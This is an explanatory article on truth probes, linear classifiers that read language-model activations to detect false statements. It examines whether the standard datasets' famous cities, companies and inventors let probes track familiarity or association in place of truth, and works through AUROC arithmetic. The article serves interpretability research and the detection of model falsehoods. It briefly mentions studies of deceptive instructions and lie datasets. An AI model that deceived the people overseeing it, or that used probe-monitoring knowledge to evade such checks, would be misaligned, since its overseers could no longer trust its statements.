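# Well-Known Entities in the Datasets Used to Train and Test Truth Probes

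## What is a truth probe, and what does it mean for a model to know an entity?

A truth probe is a small classifier that uses the numbers a language model computes internally while processing a statement to predict whether the statement is true. Researchers build truth probes to find out whether models represent truth and, more practically, to detect false output that is as fluent as true output. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained an early one and proposed running it alongside a model so that statements with low scores could carry a warning. Most truth probes learn from short statements about large cities, countries, big companies, chemical elements and textbook science, which all appear very often in the text that models train on. A probe may work on such statements because the model represents truth, or because of something else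 these familiar subjects have in common.

### From a sentence to a list of numbers

A language model is a program that has learned to predict the next piece of a text. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes the steps. The model splits its input into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention mixes information from earlier tokens into each token's vector, so the vector for "bat" may lose its animal features if "baseball" came earlier in the text. The numbers in a token's vector at a given layer are called activations. Both models that Azaria and Mitchell used have 32 layers, each with 4,096 activations per token.

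"The city of Baghdad is in China" is one of the false statements that Marks and Tegmark (2023) wrote for *The Geometry of Truth*. Information in these models flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the activations over "Baghdad" cannot depend on the country, and only the activations from "China" onwards can reflect the whole claim. Probes therefore usually take their input from the end of the sentence, either the last word or the full stop. Marks and Tegmark mostly used the full stop, because the activations over the last word sometimes vary mainly with the word itself. All the sentences that end in "China" then have similar activations there, whether or not they are true.

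Choosing the layer is more of a judgement call. Azaria and Mitchell reasoned that layers near the input process low-level features of the text and that the last layer mainly predicts the next token, so they tried several layers from the middle upwards.

The information that reaches the end of a sentence depends heavily on the subject. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) summarises an account by Mor Geva and colleagues of how a model completes a prompt such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of". In this account, early layers add attributes of Obama to the vectors over his name. Attention in the middle layers carries this information to the last token, and the upper layers extract the attribute needed to complete the prompt. So the activations at the end of a statement may hold much more than its truth value, including what the model has stored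 about the subject and how much.

### How to train a linear probe

The word "probe" comes from *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which attached simple classifiers to a network's layers, without altering the network, to measure how well a straight boundary could separate the classes at each layer. In language research, the method spread through questions about grammar. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the basic idea as training a classifier to predict a linguistic property from a model's representations. A truth probe is trained the same way to predict whether a statement is true.

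To build a truth probe, a researcher collects statements labeled true or false, runs each one through the model, and saves the activation vector x at one chosen layer and token. The researcher then trains a classifier on the saved vectors and their labels.

The simplest linear probe needs only two averages. Let μ⁺ be the mean activation vector of the true statements and μ⁻ that of the false ones. The probe's direction is

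θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

which points from the average false statement to the average true one. For a new statement with activation x, the probe multiplies x and θ entry by entry, adds up the products to get θ·x, and passes the sum through the logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The score σ(θ·x) serves as the probability that the statement is true. Marks and Tegmark first subtract the dataset's mean from every activation, so that a score of 0.5 marks the boundary.

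Suppose each activation had two numbers instead of 4,096. If the true statements average (3, 1), the false ones average (1, 1), and there are equally many of each, then θ = (2, 0) and the overall mean is (2, 1). If the Baghdad statement has the activation (1.5, 4), subtracting the mean leaves x = (−0.5, 3). Then θ·x = −1 and the score is about 0.27, so the probe labels the statement false. The second number doesn't affect the score, even though it is far from its average, because true and false statements have the same average for it.

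Logistic regression, the other common method, instead adjusts the direction step by step until the scores fit the training labels as closely as possible. The two methods can produce different directions. When another feature interferes with the separation, logistic regression tilts its direction to avoid it, and Marks and Tegmark argue that the resulting direction can separate the statements well without accurately showing where the model represents truth. With either method, the direction along which the probe separates true from false statements is its truth direction. Some probes are not linear and have no single direction. Azaria and Mitchell's classifier, for example, is a small neural network with three hidden layers. Linear methods remain in everyday use, and *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (Bhandari, M R and colleagues, 2026) compares its non-linear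 probe with both difference-in-means and logistic regression.

A probe that separates the two classes has found some difference between them in the activations, but that difference may not be truth. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) urge care in drawing conclusions from the mere presence of information in a model.

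### Transfer and AUROC

Researchers usually check a probe with a transfer test, training it on one dataset and measuring it on another. Azaria and Mitchell wrote statements on six topics, trained on five and tested on the sixth. In one test, Marks and Tegmark trained on statements about cities and tested on statements about what Spanish words mean. They also changed the form of the sentences by inserting "not" or by joining two statements with "and" or "or".

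Probes are tested on other datasets because they may have learned a quirk of their training data. For example, learning that statements ending in one country's name tend to be true would not help a probe on Spanish vocabulary. Good transfer is therefore evidence against explanations that apply only to the training dataset, but not against the probe having learned some other feature that correlates with truth in both datasets. Bhandari and colleagues list three possible causes of poor transfer: the probe learned a shortcut specific to its training data, the probe was too simple, or the model has no general representation of correctness.

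Researchers report transfer either as accuracy, the share of statements the probe labels correctly, or as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For truth probes, AUROC is the chance that the probe scores a random true statement higher than a random false one. Ten true and ten false statements make a hundred true-false pairs, and if the probe scores the true statement higher in ninety of them, the AUROC is 0.9. *Bayes' theorem, the ROC diagram and reference values* explains the same measure for medical diagnostic tests, as the chance that a test ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

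An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, and random scores would produce 0.5. According to Google's *Machine Learning Glossary*, the measure doesn't depend on the threshold, the score above which a statement counts as true. This is important in transfer tests because all the scores may shift upwards together on a new dataset. Accuracy can then fall to the level of guessing while the order of the statements, and so the AUROC, stays the same. AUROC can also measure how well a score separates famous names from obscure ones.

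### Four meanings of "well known"

"Well known" can describe an entity, a pair of entities, a fact stored in a model, or a belief that people hold, and one of these can be well known when the others are not.

Subject familiarity is how often the subject appeared in the model's training data, regardless of what the text said about it. Baghdad is a familiar subject, while Tiztoutine, a town in Morocco that Azaria and Mitchell use as an example, is unfamiliar. Familiarity depends only on the subject, so it is the same in "The city of Baghdad is in Iraq" as in "The city of Baghdad is in China".

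Researchers seldom directly measure how often an entity appears in a model's training data, because counting mentions across billions of tokens takes a lot of computation and many developers keep their training text private. Mallen and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, therefore used the monthly page views of an entity's Wikipedia article as a stand-in for how often people discuss it. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) compares page views with exposure in the training data itself. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) instead uses the average log-probability a model assigns to the tokens of an entity's name, which is higher for names the model can predict more easily.

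Association is the strength of the model's link between a particular subject and a particular object. Marks and Tegmark give the example of Beijing and China, where the link matches the truth. But a strong association only indicates that two names are related, not how, so it can also lead a model to a false statement. Cheang and colleagues point out that "Barack Obama" and "Chicago" often occur together, which can lead a model to the false statement that Obama was born in Chicago. He was born in Honolulu. Their example of a true statement from the same link, that he studied in Chicago, appears to be the same kind of mistake, since he taught law there.

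A model knows a fact if it can reliably recall it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes knowing a fact from encoding it. A model encodes a fact if it can reproduce it when given the passage where the fact originally appeared. It knows the fact only if it answers each of four questions correctly more often than not. Two of the questions ask for the object and two ask for the subject, in different wordings.

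One of their examples shows how a famous subject can have an obscure attribute. The band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. Oasis is very familiar, but far fewer texts mention that venue, so a model that has stored plenty about the band may still be unable to name the club. It may also answer the question in one direction but not the other. Mallen and colleagues similarly point out that, even for the same subject and object, a model may have memorised a much-discussed relation but not a rarely discussed one.

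*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) instead defines knowledge by ranking. A model's knowledge of a question is the share of all pairs of one correct and one plausible but incorrect answer in which the correct answer scores higher. This is close to an AUROC for a single question. The score may come from the model's output probabilities or from a probe on its activations, so under this definition how much a model knows depends partly on which score is used.

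Knowing an entity is a looser notion than knowing a fact. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked models for several attributes of each entity. They called an entity known if the model got at least two right and unknown if it got all of them wrong, and discarded the rest. Their examples include LeBron James, a known basketball player, and Wilson Brown, an unknown one who does not exist. They acknowledge that a model can guess an attribute of an entity it does not know, or get the tested attributes wrong while knowing others. A model that knows an entity in this sense knows some facts about it, but may not know a given one.

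Finally, a statement can be well known because people widely believe it. For centuries, most people who thought about it believed that the sun orbits the Earth. That claim appears often in a model's training data, so the model strongly associates its subject with its object, but it can also recall that the claim is false. For most statements in the usual datasets, what people widely believe is also true. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their statements are simple and uncontroversial, and so cannot be used to separate what is true from what is widely believed.

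### Two forms of the question

A truth probe may be detecting familiarity instead of truth, which is a case of an old concern about probes in general. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) warns that a classifier can appear to detect a concept that is absent from the activations if a correlated feature is present. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) lists style, topic and frequency as features that are confounded with truth in natural text. Familiarity with the subject alone is a weak explanation when a dataset gives each subject as many true statements as false ones. Association between subject and object is a stronger explanation, since "Baghdad" is associated with "Iraq" far more than with "China". Cheang and colleagues defend a version of this view, in which a model's internal states mainly reflect whether it is drawing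 on stored associations with the subject, and those associations can produce a falsehood as easily as a truth. If they are right, a probe should give high scores to false statements that pair a famous subject with a closely associated object, such as the claim that Obama was born in Chicago.

Alternatively, the probe may have found a real truth direction that works only for familiar subjects. The probe should then classify the Chicago statement as false, at least if the model knows where Obama was born, and should lose accuracy as subjects become more obscure. This loss could have two causes. The model may not know the facts about Tiztoutine, in which case its activations contain no information about their truth. Or it may know the facts but represent their truth in a way that a probe trained on statements about Baghdad and Beijing does not detect, which would be a defect of the probe. To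 distinguish these causes, a researcher has to check what the model can recall about each obscure subject before scoring the probe on it.

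## Which entities are in the standard datasets, and how well known are they?

Many of the statements used to train and test truth probes come from two collections from 2023. Azaria and Mitchell wrote theirs because they could not find an existing set of clearly true and false sentences on separate topics. Marks and Tegmark wrote most of theirs and borrowed the rest. In 2024, Lennart Bürger, Fred Hamprecht and Boaz Nadler combined parts of both collections for *Truth is Universal*, and other researchers now reuse the combined set.

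### Turning tables into sentences

Azaria and Mitchell started from tables in which each row describes one entity. The row for hydrogen lists its atomic number (1), symbol (H), standard state (gas) and group (nonmetal), along with the fact that it is the most abundant element in the universe. They made true statements by inserting an entity's name and one of its values into a template, as in "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1". For the false version, they used the value from another row chosen at random, which gave hydrogen the atomic number 34. If the two values were the same, as they would be for the standard state of two gases, they picked again.

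Azaria and Mitchell used this method for cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals and companies. They had no table of scientific facts, so they asked ChatGPT for facts "well known to humans" and then for the opposite of each one. For example, "The sky is often cloudy when it's going to rain" became "The sky is often clear when it's going to rain". Two people checked the results, and Azaria and Mitchell removed 48 facts that at least one checker questioned.

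The collection has 6,084 sentences but far fewer entities. The companies are the top 200 in the 2022 Forbes Global 2000, a ranking of the world's largest public companies, so the 1,200 company sentences average about six per company. The periodic table has only 118 elements, so the element sentences average roughly eight per element. The same subject therefore appears with several properties, some much less well known than the subject itself. For example, *Prompt-Guided Internal States for Hallucination Detection of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) quotes a sentence about the use of silver in catalytic converters.

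It is less clear how the cities were chosen. Azaria and Mitchell downloaded them from SimpleMaps, a supplier of geographic data, and their description of the dataset mentions no minimum population or other rule. *Weakly Supervised Detection of Hallucinations in LLM Activations* (2023), which used a copy from before the public release, reports 7,573 city sentences after removing duplicates. The published dataset has 1,458, though the other five topics are the same size in both versions. Someone evidently cut the city sentences to about a fifth, but the published description doesn't explain which ones were kept.

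Some of the city sentences state that a name is the name of a city, or of a country, instead of giving a location. Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) found this template when they reran the original experiments in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* They left it out of their own version because, with only two possible values, it produces too many easy items.

### Large cities, common words and number words

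Marks and Tegmark built their cities dataset from GeoNames, an open geographic database, keeping only cities with more than 500,000 people. They then removed any city that shared its name with another on the list, any city outside a hand-picked set of widely recognised countries, and all city-states. Each remaining city appears in one true statement and one false one.

Marks and Tegmark drew the wrong country for each false statement with a probability equal to that country's share of the true statements. China therefore appears about as often in false statements as in true ones. If they had drawn evenly from all countries, "China" would have ended many true statements and few false ones, because China has many large cities. A probe could then have scored well by treating the word as a sign of truth.

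The Spanish vocabulary set pairs half of a list of common Spanish words with their correct translations and the other half with random wrong translations from the same list. Marks, who speaks Spanish, then deleted the ambiguous cases by hand. Unlike a city, each Spanish word appears only once, so the set is balanced between true and false overall but not for each word.

Two more datasets compare number words, as in "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". They use the numbers from fifty-one to ninety-nine, excluding multiples of ten, which gives 45 words and 45 × 44 = 1,980 ordered pairs. Marks and Tegmark avoided small numbers because one and ten are much farther apart in LLaMA-13B's activations than fifty and sixty are, and this difference would have dominated their plots.

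Marks and Tegmark call all of these sets curated. They added three uncurated sets to check that their results held for messier material, and they warn that the statements in these are sometimes ambiguous, malformed or hard to understand. The first is Azaria and Mitchell's set of company statements. The second is CommonClaim, by Stephen Casper and colleagues, which consists of sentences that GPT-3 wrote and people labeled. Marks and Tegmark kept only the sentences on which the labelers agreed. The third is CounterFact, by Kevin Meng and colleagues, which links specific people, places and organisations to attributes such as a language or a religion. It includes a false alternative for each fact, so every fact yields a matched pair of true and false statements.

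| Collection | Dataset | Source and selection | Template or example | Statements | How the false ones arise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azaria and Mitchell | Cities | SimpleMaps; no rule stated | "Oranjestad is a city in Aruba" | 1,458 | Value from another row |
| | Inventions | Wikipedia list of inventors | "Grace Hopper invented the COBOL programming language" | 876 | Value from another row |
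| | Chemical elements | PubChem periodic table | "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1" | 930 | Value from another row |
| | Animals | National Geographic Kids | "The llama has a diet of herbivore" | 1,008 | Value from another row |
| | Companies | Top 200 of the Forbes Global 2000 for 2022 | "Meta Platforms has headquarters in United States" | 1,200 | Value from another row |
| | Scientific facts | ChatGPT, with two human checkers | No fixed form | 612 | ChatGPT wrote the opposite |
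| Marks and Tegmark | Cities | GeoNames; over 500,000 people, unique name, widely recognised country, no city-states | "The city of [city] is in [country]" | 1,496 | Another country, drawn by its share of the true statements |
| | Spanish words | List of common words | "The Spanish word '[word]' means '[English word]'" | 354 | Random English word from the list |
| | Number words | Fifty-one to ninety-nine, without multiples of ten | "x is larger than y"; "x is smaller than y" | 1,980 each | Wrong order |
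| | CommonClaim (adapted) | GPT-3 output on which human labelers agreed | No fixed form | 4,450 | People labeled them false |
| | CounterFact (adapted) | Factual recall statements that form full sentences | "Olaus Rudbeck spoke the language Swedish" | 31,960 | Alternative supplied with CounterFact |
| Bürger and colleagues | Element symbols | Part of Azaria and Mitchell's set | "[element] has the symbol [symbol]" | 186 | Inherited |
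| | Animal classes | Part of Azaria and Mitchell's set | "The [animal] is a [class]" | 164 | Inherited |
| | Inventors | Part of Azaria and Mitchell's set | "[inventor] lived in [country]" | 406 | Inherited |
| | Facts | Part of Azaria and Mitchell's set | No fixed form | 561 | Inherited |

Bürger and colleagues take their other two topics, cities and Spanish words, from Marks and Tegmark. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) lists the sizes of all six topics, which total 3,167 affirmative statements. Cities make up 47% of these, so any average over statements instead of topics depends heavily on how well a probe handles large cities.

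### Why the authors wanted familiar subjects

Azaria and Mitchell required every statement to rest on information in the model's training data. They were looking for an internal sign that a model treats a sentence as true, and a model has no basis for doing so if it was never trained on the relevant information. Marks and Tegmark similarly wanted to separate how a model represents truth from how much it knows, so they restricted their curated datasets to statements their models were "very likely to understand".

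Using familiar subjects makes it less likely that a probe fails merely because the model lacks the facts. It doesn't rule out the possibility that a probe succeeds because the subjects are familiar, but in 2023 the pressing worry was that probes were failing. Marks and Tegmark cite an earlier finding by Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann that Azaria and Mitchell's classifier stopped working on statements containing the word "not".

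A fact can be in a model's training data without the model having retained it. Azaria and Mitchell inferred presence from the kind of source they used and did not test what each model could recall. Servedio and colleagues criticise this, arguing that testing a model on a niche fact that is true but unknown to it reveals little about whether it can judge truth, and that the dataset does not account for gaps in a particular model's knowledge. They then built a version filtered for facts that the model seems to know.

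Marks and Tegmark's requirement is about understanding, which is closer to what a probe needs, and they have some evidence that the cities meet it. The log-probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigns to a city statement correlates with the statement's truth at r = 0.85, which would be very unlikely unless the model knew where most of the cities are. But this evidence comes from one large model, and researchers have since used the same cities to probe models with as few as two billion parameters.

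Both pairs of authors wanted clear labels and facts that the model could plausibly have learned. Long lists of large cities and companies provide both. These lists also favour subjects that appear often in text, although neither pair set out to collect famous entities or used a measure of fame.

### The same entities in different datasets

Eight of the twelve datasets that Marks and Tegmark list draw on just three lists of subjects. The cities appear in plain statements, negated statements, pairs joined by "and", and pairs joined by "or". The Spanish words appear in plain and negated statements, and the 45 number words are used for both "larger than" and "smaller than". These changes of form add no new entities, since "The city of Paris is not in Australia" has the same kind of subject as the sentence it came from.

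Bürger and colleagues extended this design to all six of their topics. Each topic comes in four forms, which gives 24 datasets built on six lists.

Researchers reuse statements from earlier papers. Azaria and Mitchell wrote the company statements, Levinstein and Herrmann used them to criticise Azaria and Mitchell's probe, and Marks and Tegmark took them from Levinstein and Herrmann's files to test generalisation. Other researchers have reused whole collections. *Pruning Weights but Not Truth* (2025) and *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* both describe the six topics of Bürger and colleagues in almost the same words and add the same negations. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) also uses these topics, but because some inventors share their names with other people, it adds "the inventor" before the name, as in "The inventor Thomas Edison lived in the U.S."

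Zhang and colleagues evaluate their method on Azaria and Mitchell's six topics and on the 24 datasets of Bürger and colleagues, which they rename LogicStruct. The two collections overlap, which is easy to miss. LogicStruct's statements about elements, animals, inventors and scientific facts are all subsets of Azaria and Mitchell's. Good results on both collections are therefore weaker evidence than good results on two independent ones.

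Even critics of the datasets have kept the same entities. Servedio and colleagues built a harder version of the data by replacing false statements such as "The zebra uses flying for locomotion" with ones that are plausible according to the model. They filled the templates from the same tables, so the new statements are about the same cities, companies and animals. To avoid those tables, they had to build a separate dataset from quiz questions.

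Datasets with different subjects can still have the same objects. Statements about cities and about where inventors lived end with the name of a country, as do some statements about company headquarters. Moving a probe from cities to inventors changes all the subjects but keeps many of the final words, and most probes take their input from the end of the sentence. The datasets of cities, Spanish words and number words have no subjects or objects in common, so the reuse of entities cannot explain the results of tests between them.

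A dataset's name doesn't always identify its contents. "Cities" can mean Azaria and Mitchell's set or the quite different one by Marks and Tegmark. Marks and Tegmark's set has 1,496 statements in most descriptions but 1,594 in a recent one, a difference of 49 cities at two statements each.

### What researchers used in 2026

That larger count comes from Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, who still rely entirely on cities for their factual material. They define six tasks of increasing difficulty. The easiest uses simple statements such as "Paris is in France", and the hardest lists six cities and states how many are in Germany and how many are in Greece. They deliberately based all six tasks on knowledge of city locations, so a drop in accuracy on the harder tasks is unlikely to come from missing facts. Strictly, though, their conclusions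 about factual statements apply only to statements about where cities are.

*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) also uses Marks and Tegmark's datasets, to test how well a classifier can do from the wording alone. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) uses newer datasets on city locations, drug indications and word definitions. Its city template is nearly the same as Marks and Tegmark's, but the minimum population is 30,000 instead of 500,000, so the dataset includes many much smaller towns. It also includes invented cities.

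Other work from 2026 has dropped the standard datasets. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, needed statements paired with a relevant passage, so they used fact-checked claims, claims about films, questions about legal bills and a synthetic set in which the passage may contradict what the model has learned. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (2026) combines five kinds of truth (definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical) with several sets of lies and deceptive answers. The aim in both cases was a wider range of claims, and any change in how famous the subjects are would be a by-product.

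*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) fills short templates with one true and one false object, as earlier work did, but takes its entities from Wikidata5M. This is a large collection of facts from Wikidata, the structured database that accompanies Wikipedia. The paper uses 37 relations in which a subject normally has only one correct object, because otherwise a swapped object might also be true. In one pair of statements, Bruce Darnell served in the United States Army or, falsely, in the Marine Corps. Darnell is an American model who is well known to German television viewers but not to most Americans.

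*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) explicitly includes popularity in its design. For its probes, it uses TruthfulQA, which has 817 questions that people often answer wrongly and 5,882 true and false answers. It also samples questions from each quarter of the popularity range in PopQA, which Mallen and colleagues built with Wikipedia page views attached. Nothing comparable exists for the cities, companies or inventors in the standard sets.

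Researchers still use the standard datasets, though they now use others as well. Many results that later papers build on, including the 2023 and 2024 transfer results, come from the standard datasets.

### How to measure fame

Researchers commonly measure how well known an entity is by its Wikipedia page views, the amount of information about it in Wikidata, or its number of mentions in a publicly searchable training corpus.

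Wikipedia page views are free and cover almost every entity with an article. However, they record what people look up rather than the text a model learns from. News events can raise views even if they happened after the model was trained. Page views are available only from July 2015. They also depend on the article's language, so views of the English article on a large Chinese city will understate how much text exists about it, most of which is probably in Chinese.

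Wikidata stores facts as separate statements, such as a person's date of birth or a city's population, and the number of statements about an entity can be used as a proxy for how well known it is. *Beyond Questions* (2026) used this count to split a random sample of entities into three groups. About 62% had fewer than 20 statements, 33% had between 20 and 49, and 5% had 50 or more. But the count depends on what volunteers and automated imports have entered, so an entity can have many statements even if few people write about it. The count also may not predict how much a model can recall about an entity. When *Beyond Questions* tested three models on 200 entities from each group, the effect of popularity varied by model. Popularity made almost no difference for Llama 4 Scout, whose recall, the share of the relevant facts that it produced, stayed between 0.06 and 0.08 in every group.

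Counting an entity's mentions in the training text comes closest to measuring what "familiar" means here, and this is now possible for a few models. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* counts mentions for OLMo, a family of models with public training data. Indexing the 7.4 trillion tokens took a week on 16 large computers. The study then drew 5,000 random entities of each of five types from Wikidata, counted how often each entity's name or alternative names occurred, and kept the 200 most and 200 least frequent of each type.

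Across all of these entities, the counts had an average rank correlation of 0.755 with page views, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. This is weaker support for page views than it seems, because the selection of entities explains most of the correlation. A measure can score about as high just by separating very common names from very rare ones. If it put all 200 frequent entities above all 200 rare ones and ordered each group at random, its expected correlation would be 0.75. Ranks from 1 to 400 have a variance of about 13,333. The two groups have average ranks of 100.5 and 300.5, each 100 away from the overall mean, so the split between them accounts for 100² = 10,000 of that variance, and 10,000 / 13,333 = 0.75.

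The correlations within each group are more informative, averaging 0.41 for the frequent entities and 0.10 for the rare ones. For locations, the type that matters most for truth probes, the correlation is 0.70 among the frequent entities and −0.02 among the rare ones. Page views should therefore give a reasonable ranking of places that appear very often, such as world capitals, but they are nearly useless for deciding which of two obscure towns appears more often in a model's training data. The study doesn't cover the 4,600 entities of each type between these extremes, which may well include many cities of half a million people.

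Corpus counts also have weaknesses. A count of "Apple" includes the fruit, and a count of "us" for the United States would include the pronoun. The OLMo study had GPT-4.1 remove ambiguous alternative names for this reason. The same problem affects the inventors that led *Probing the Geometry of Truth* to change its template, since mentions of a namesake would make an obscure inventor look familiar. Most truth-probe experiments use Llama or Gemma models, whose training text is not public, so counts from OLMo's corpus only estimate what that text contains.

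### Are the entities really famous?

No one appears to have published counts of page views, Wikidata statements or training mentions for the entities in any of these datasets. The claim that these entities are well known rests on the datasets' selection rules and on examples, both of which only partly support it.

The rules favour large, unambiguous entities, which are often but not always famous. Venice and Florence have fewer than 500,000 residents, so they fall below Marks and Tegmark's threshold. Singapore is excluded because it is a city-state, and Hyderabad would be excluded because India and Pakistan each have a large city of that name. Korla, in the far west of China, is included, as are Jilin and Al Ain. All three appear in examples that *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* gives from the data of Bürger and colleagues, though few readers outside their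 regions could place all three on a map. Much the same is true of companies, because the Forbes ranking is based on sales, profits, assets and market value, and so puts large Chinese state banks next to Amazon and Apple.

Azaria and Mitchell's dataset includes smaller cities. One of their example true statements is about Oranjestad, the capital of Aruba, which has a few tens of thousands of inhabitants, less than a tenth of the minimum population Marks and Tegmark required. Their inventors include Grace Hopper but also the less famous Narinder Singh Kapany, a pioneer of fibre optics. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* illustrates the inventors topic with Edwin Herbert Hall. Physicists know him for the Hall effect, but few other people have heard of him.

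CounterFact probably contains the most obscure subjects. Marks and Tegmark's two examples are Olaus Rudbeck, a seventeenth-century Swedish scientist, and the Malacca sultanate, a state on the Malay Peninsula that fell to the Portuguese in 1511. CounterFact has 31,960 statements, nearly twice as many as Marks and Tegmark's other true/false datasets combined, so describing their material as a set of household names would leave out most of it. But they used CounterFact only for testing, and trained their main probes on statements about cities and number words.

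Almost all the subjects in the curated sets are well documented compared with everything else that has a name, though an educated person would recognise only some of the cities and inventors. Korla and Rudbeck, for example, are obscure to most people but may not be to a model trained on most of Wikipedia and a large part of the web. The typical Wikidata entity has fewer than 20 recorded facts, and a city of 500,000 people or one of the world's 200 largest companies is far better documented than that. Tiztoutine is closer to the typical entity than any of them.

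The objects of the statements are the entities most likely to be familiar to a model. A set with hundreds of cities needs only a limited number of countries, and Marks and Tegmark included only widely recognised ones. Other objects, such as common English words, chemical symbols and the names of animal classes, are just as ordinary. Korla may appear only occasionally in the model's training data, but the countries it is paired with, such as Russia or Azerbaijan, appear very often.

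A model may not know a particular fact about a well-known entity. The chemical elements are all textbook subjects, but Azaria and Mitchell's statements cover properties such as indium's group in the periodic table, and their Llama 2 probe does worse on elements than on any other topic. This may be because the model doesn't know these facts, though the form of the statements could also contribute. Conversely, a model trained on little text about Oranjestad may still know that it is in Aruba, because nearly every text that mentions the town is likely to mention the island too.

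## Can familiarity alone separate true from false statements in these datasets?

Familiarity with the subject cannot by itself separate true from false statements in Marks and Tegmark's cities dataset, because each city appears in one true and one false statement. The link between a city and a country can still separate them, and familiarity may affect how strongly a model's activations reflect truth. Some of the other datasets don't balance their subjects this way.

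### Why a subject-only score has an AUROC of 0.5

Suppose each city has a familiarity score, such as the number of times its name appears in the training data. The true and the false statement about a city get the same score, so the true and false statements have identical lists of scores. With three cities that score 9, 5 and 2, there are nine ways to pair a true statement with a false one. The true statement scores higher in three pairs, lower in three and the same in three. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC is (3 + 1.5)/9 = 0.5. The result is the same for any number of cities and any score that depends only on the city, because whenever the true statement about Paris scores higher than the false one about Korla, the false statement about Paris also scores higher than the true one about Korla.

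This balance matters because models represent familiarity clearly. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) asked four Polish language models about famous, obscure and invented athletes, cities, writers and musicians, and recorded the activations before the models began to answer. A linear probe distinguished the famous names from the invented ones with an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00. If a probe like this read the activations over the city's name in the cities dataset, it would still have an AUROC of exactly 0.5 for truth.

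The subject also cancels when a researcher computes a truth direction from two averages. Write the activation at the end of a statement as

x = a(s) + b(s, o)

where a(s) depends only on the subject and b(s, o) depends on the object or on both together. The true and false statements are about the same cities, so a(s) has the same average in both groups, and

μ⁺ − μ⁻ = (mean of b over true statements) − (mean of b over false statements)

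If famous cities add 5 to some activation and obscure ones add 1, the averages for true and false statements rise by the same amount. Logistic regression doesn't subtract one average from the other and may give a subject feature some weight, but that feature still can't separate true statements from false ones on its own.

The cancellation is only approximate, because Marks and Tegmark train on a random 80% of the statements. If they sampled individual statements rather than pairs, about 32% of the cities (2 × 0.8 × 0.2) have only one of their two statements in the training set. Whether that statement is true or false is random, so the effects of these cities also mostly cancel. A probe that memorised the label for such a city would get the city's other statement wrong in the test.

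The way Marks and Tegmark chose the false countries also roughly balances the objects, since each country ends about as many false statements as true ones. A small imbalance may remain, because a Chinese city can't have China as its false country. If 20% of the cities were Chinese, "China" would end 20% of the true statements but only about 16% of the false ones, and a score based only on whether a statement ends in "China" would have an AUROC of 0.52.

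Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, measured a cue of about this size in other data, using pairs of true and false statements that differ in one content word. Without a full stop, the last token is the object, and its embedding, the initial vector before any processing by the model, gave an average AUROC of 0.534 across six models. With a full stop, the last token is the same in both statements, so the AUROC at that stage is 0.5. A probe that does much better than 0.534 on a balanced dataset must be using something about the combination of subject and object.

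### Association does not cancel

Association is a property of that combination, and it is usually stronger in the true statement about a city than in the false one.

The log probability that a model assigns to a statement is a rough measure of how familiar the statement is. It is the sum of the log probabilities of the tokens, each given the tokens before it. "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Paris is in Peru" are identical up to the country, so the difference between their log probabilities comes almost entirely from the probability the model gives each country after "The city of Paris is in".

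Marks and Tegmark computed the correlation between truth and LLaMA-2-70B's log probabilities for four datasets. The last column below converts each correlation into the AUROC that log probability would have as a truth score, assuming that the log probabilities of true and false statements follow bell curves of equal width.

| Dataset | Example of a true statement | Correlation with truth | Approximate AUROC |
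|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | "The city of Baghdad is in Iraq" | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| Spanish words | "The Spanish word 'imaginar' means 'to imagine'" | 0.95 | Almost 1 |
| Negated cities | "The city of Baghdad is not in China" | −0.63 | 0.13 |
| Negated Spanish words | "The Spanish word 'nariz' does not mean 'giraffe'" | −0.89 | Almost 0 |

Log probability alone would separate the ordinary city statements almost perfectly. But Azaria and Mitchell call sentence probability a weak signal of truth, which is correct when the sentences are of different kinds. Their model assigned "The Earth is flat" a probability nearly 18,000 times that of "The world is round and rotates", because probability also depends on sentence length and word frequency. A fixed template keeps most of the wording constant, so more of the remaining variation in probability comes from the link between subject and object.

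The word "not" reverses the link between association and truth. After "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B still assigns "France" the highest probability of any country, although "France" makes the statement false. A probe that detects only association should therefore do worse than guessing on negated statements.

Vicidomini found this kind of reversal in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model. A direction computed from affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on other affirmative statements and 0.079 on negated ones. But a direction computed from affirmative and negated statements together reached 0.954 on the negated ones, so the model's activations also contained information that did not reverse.

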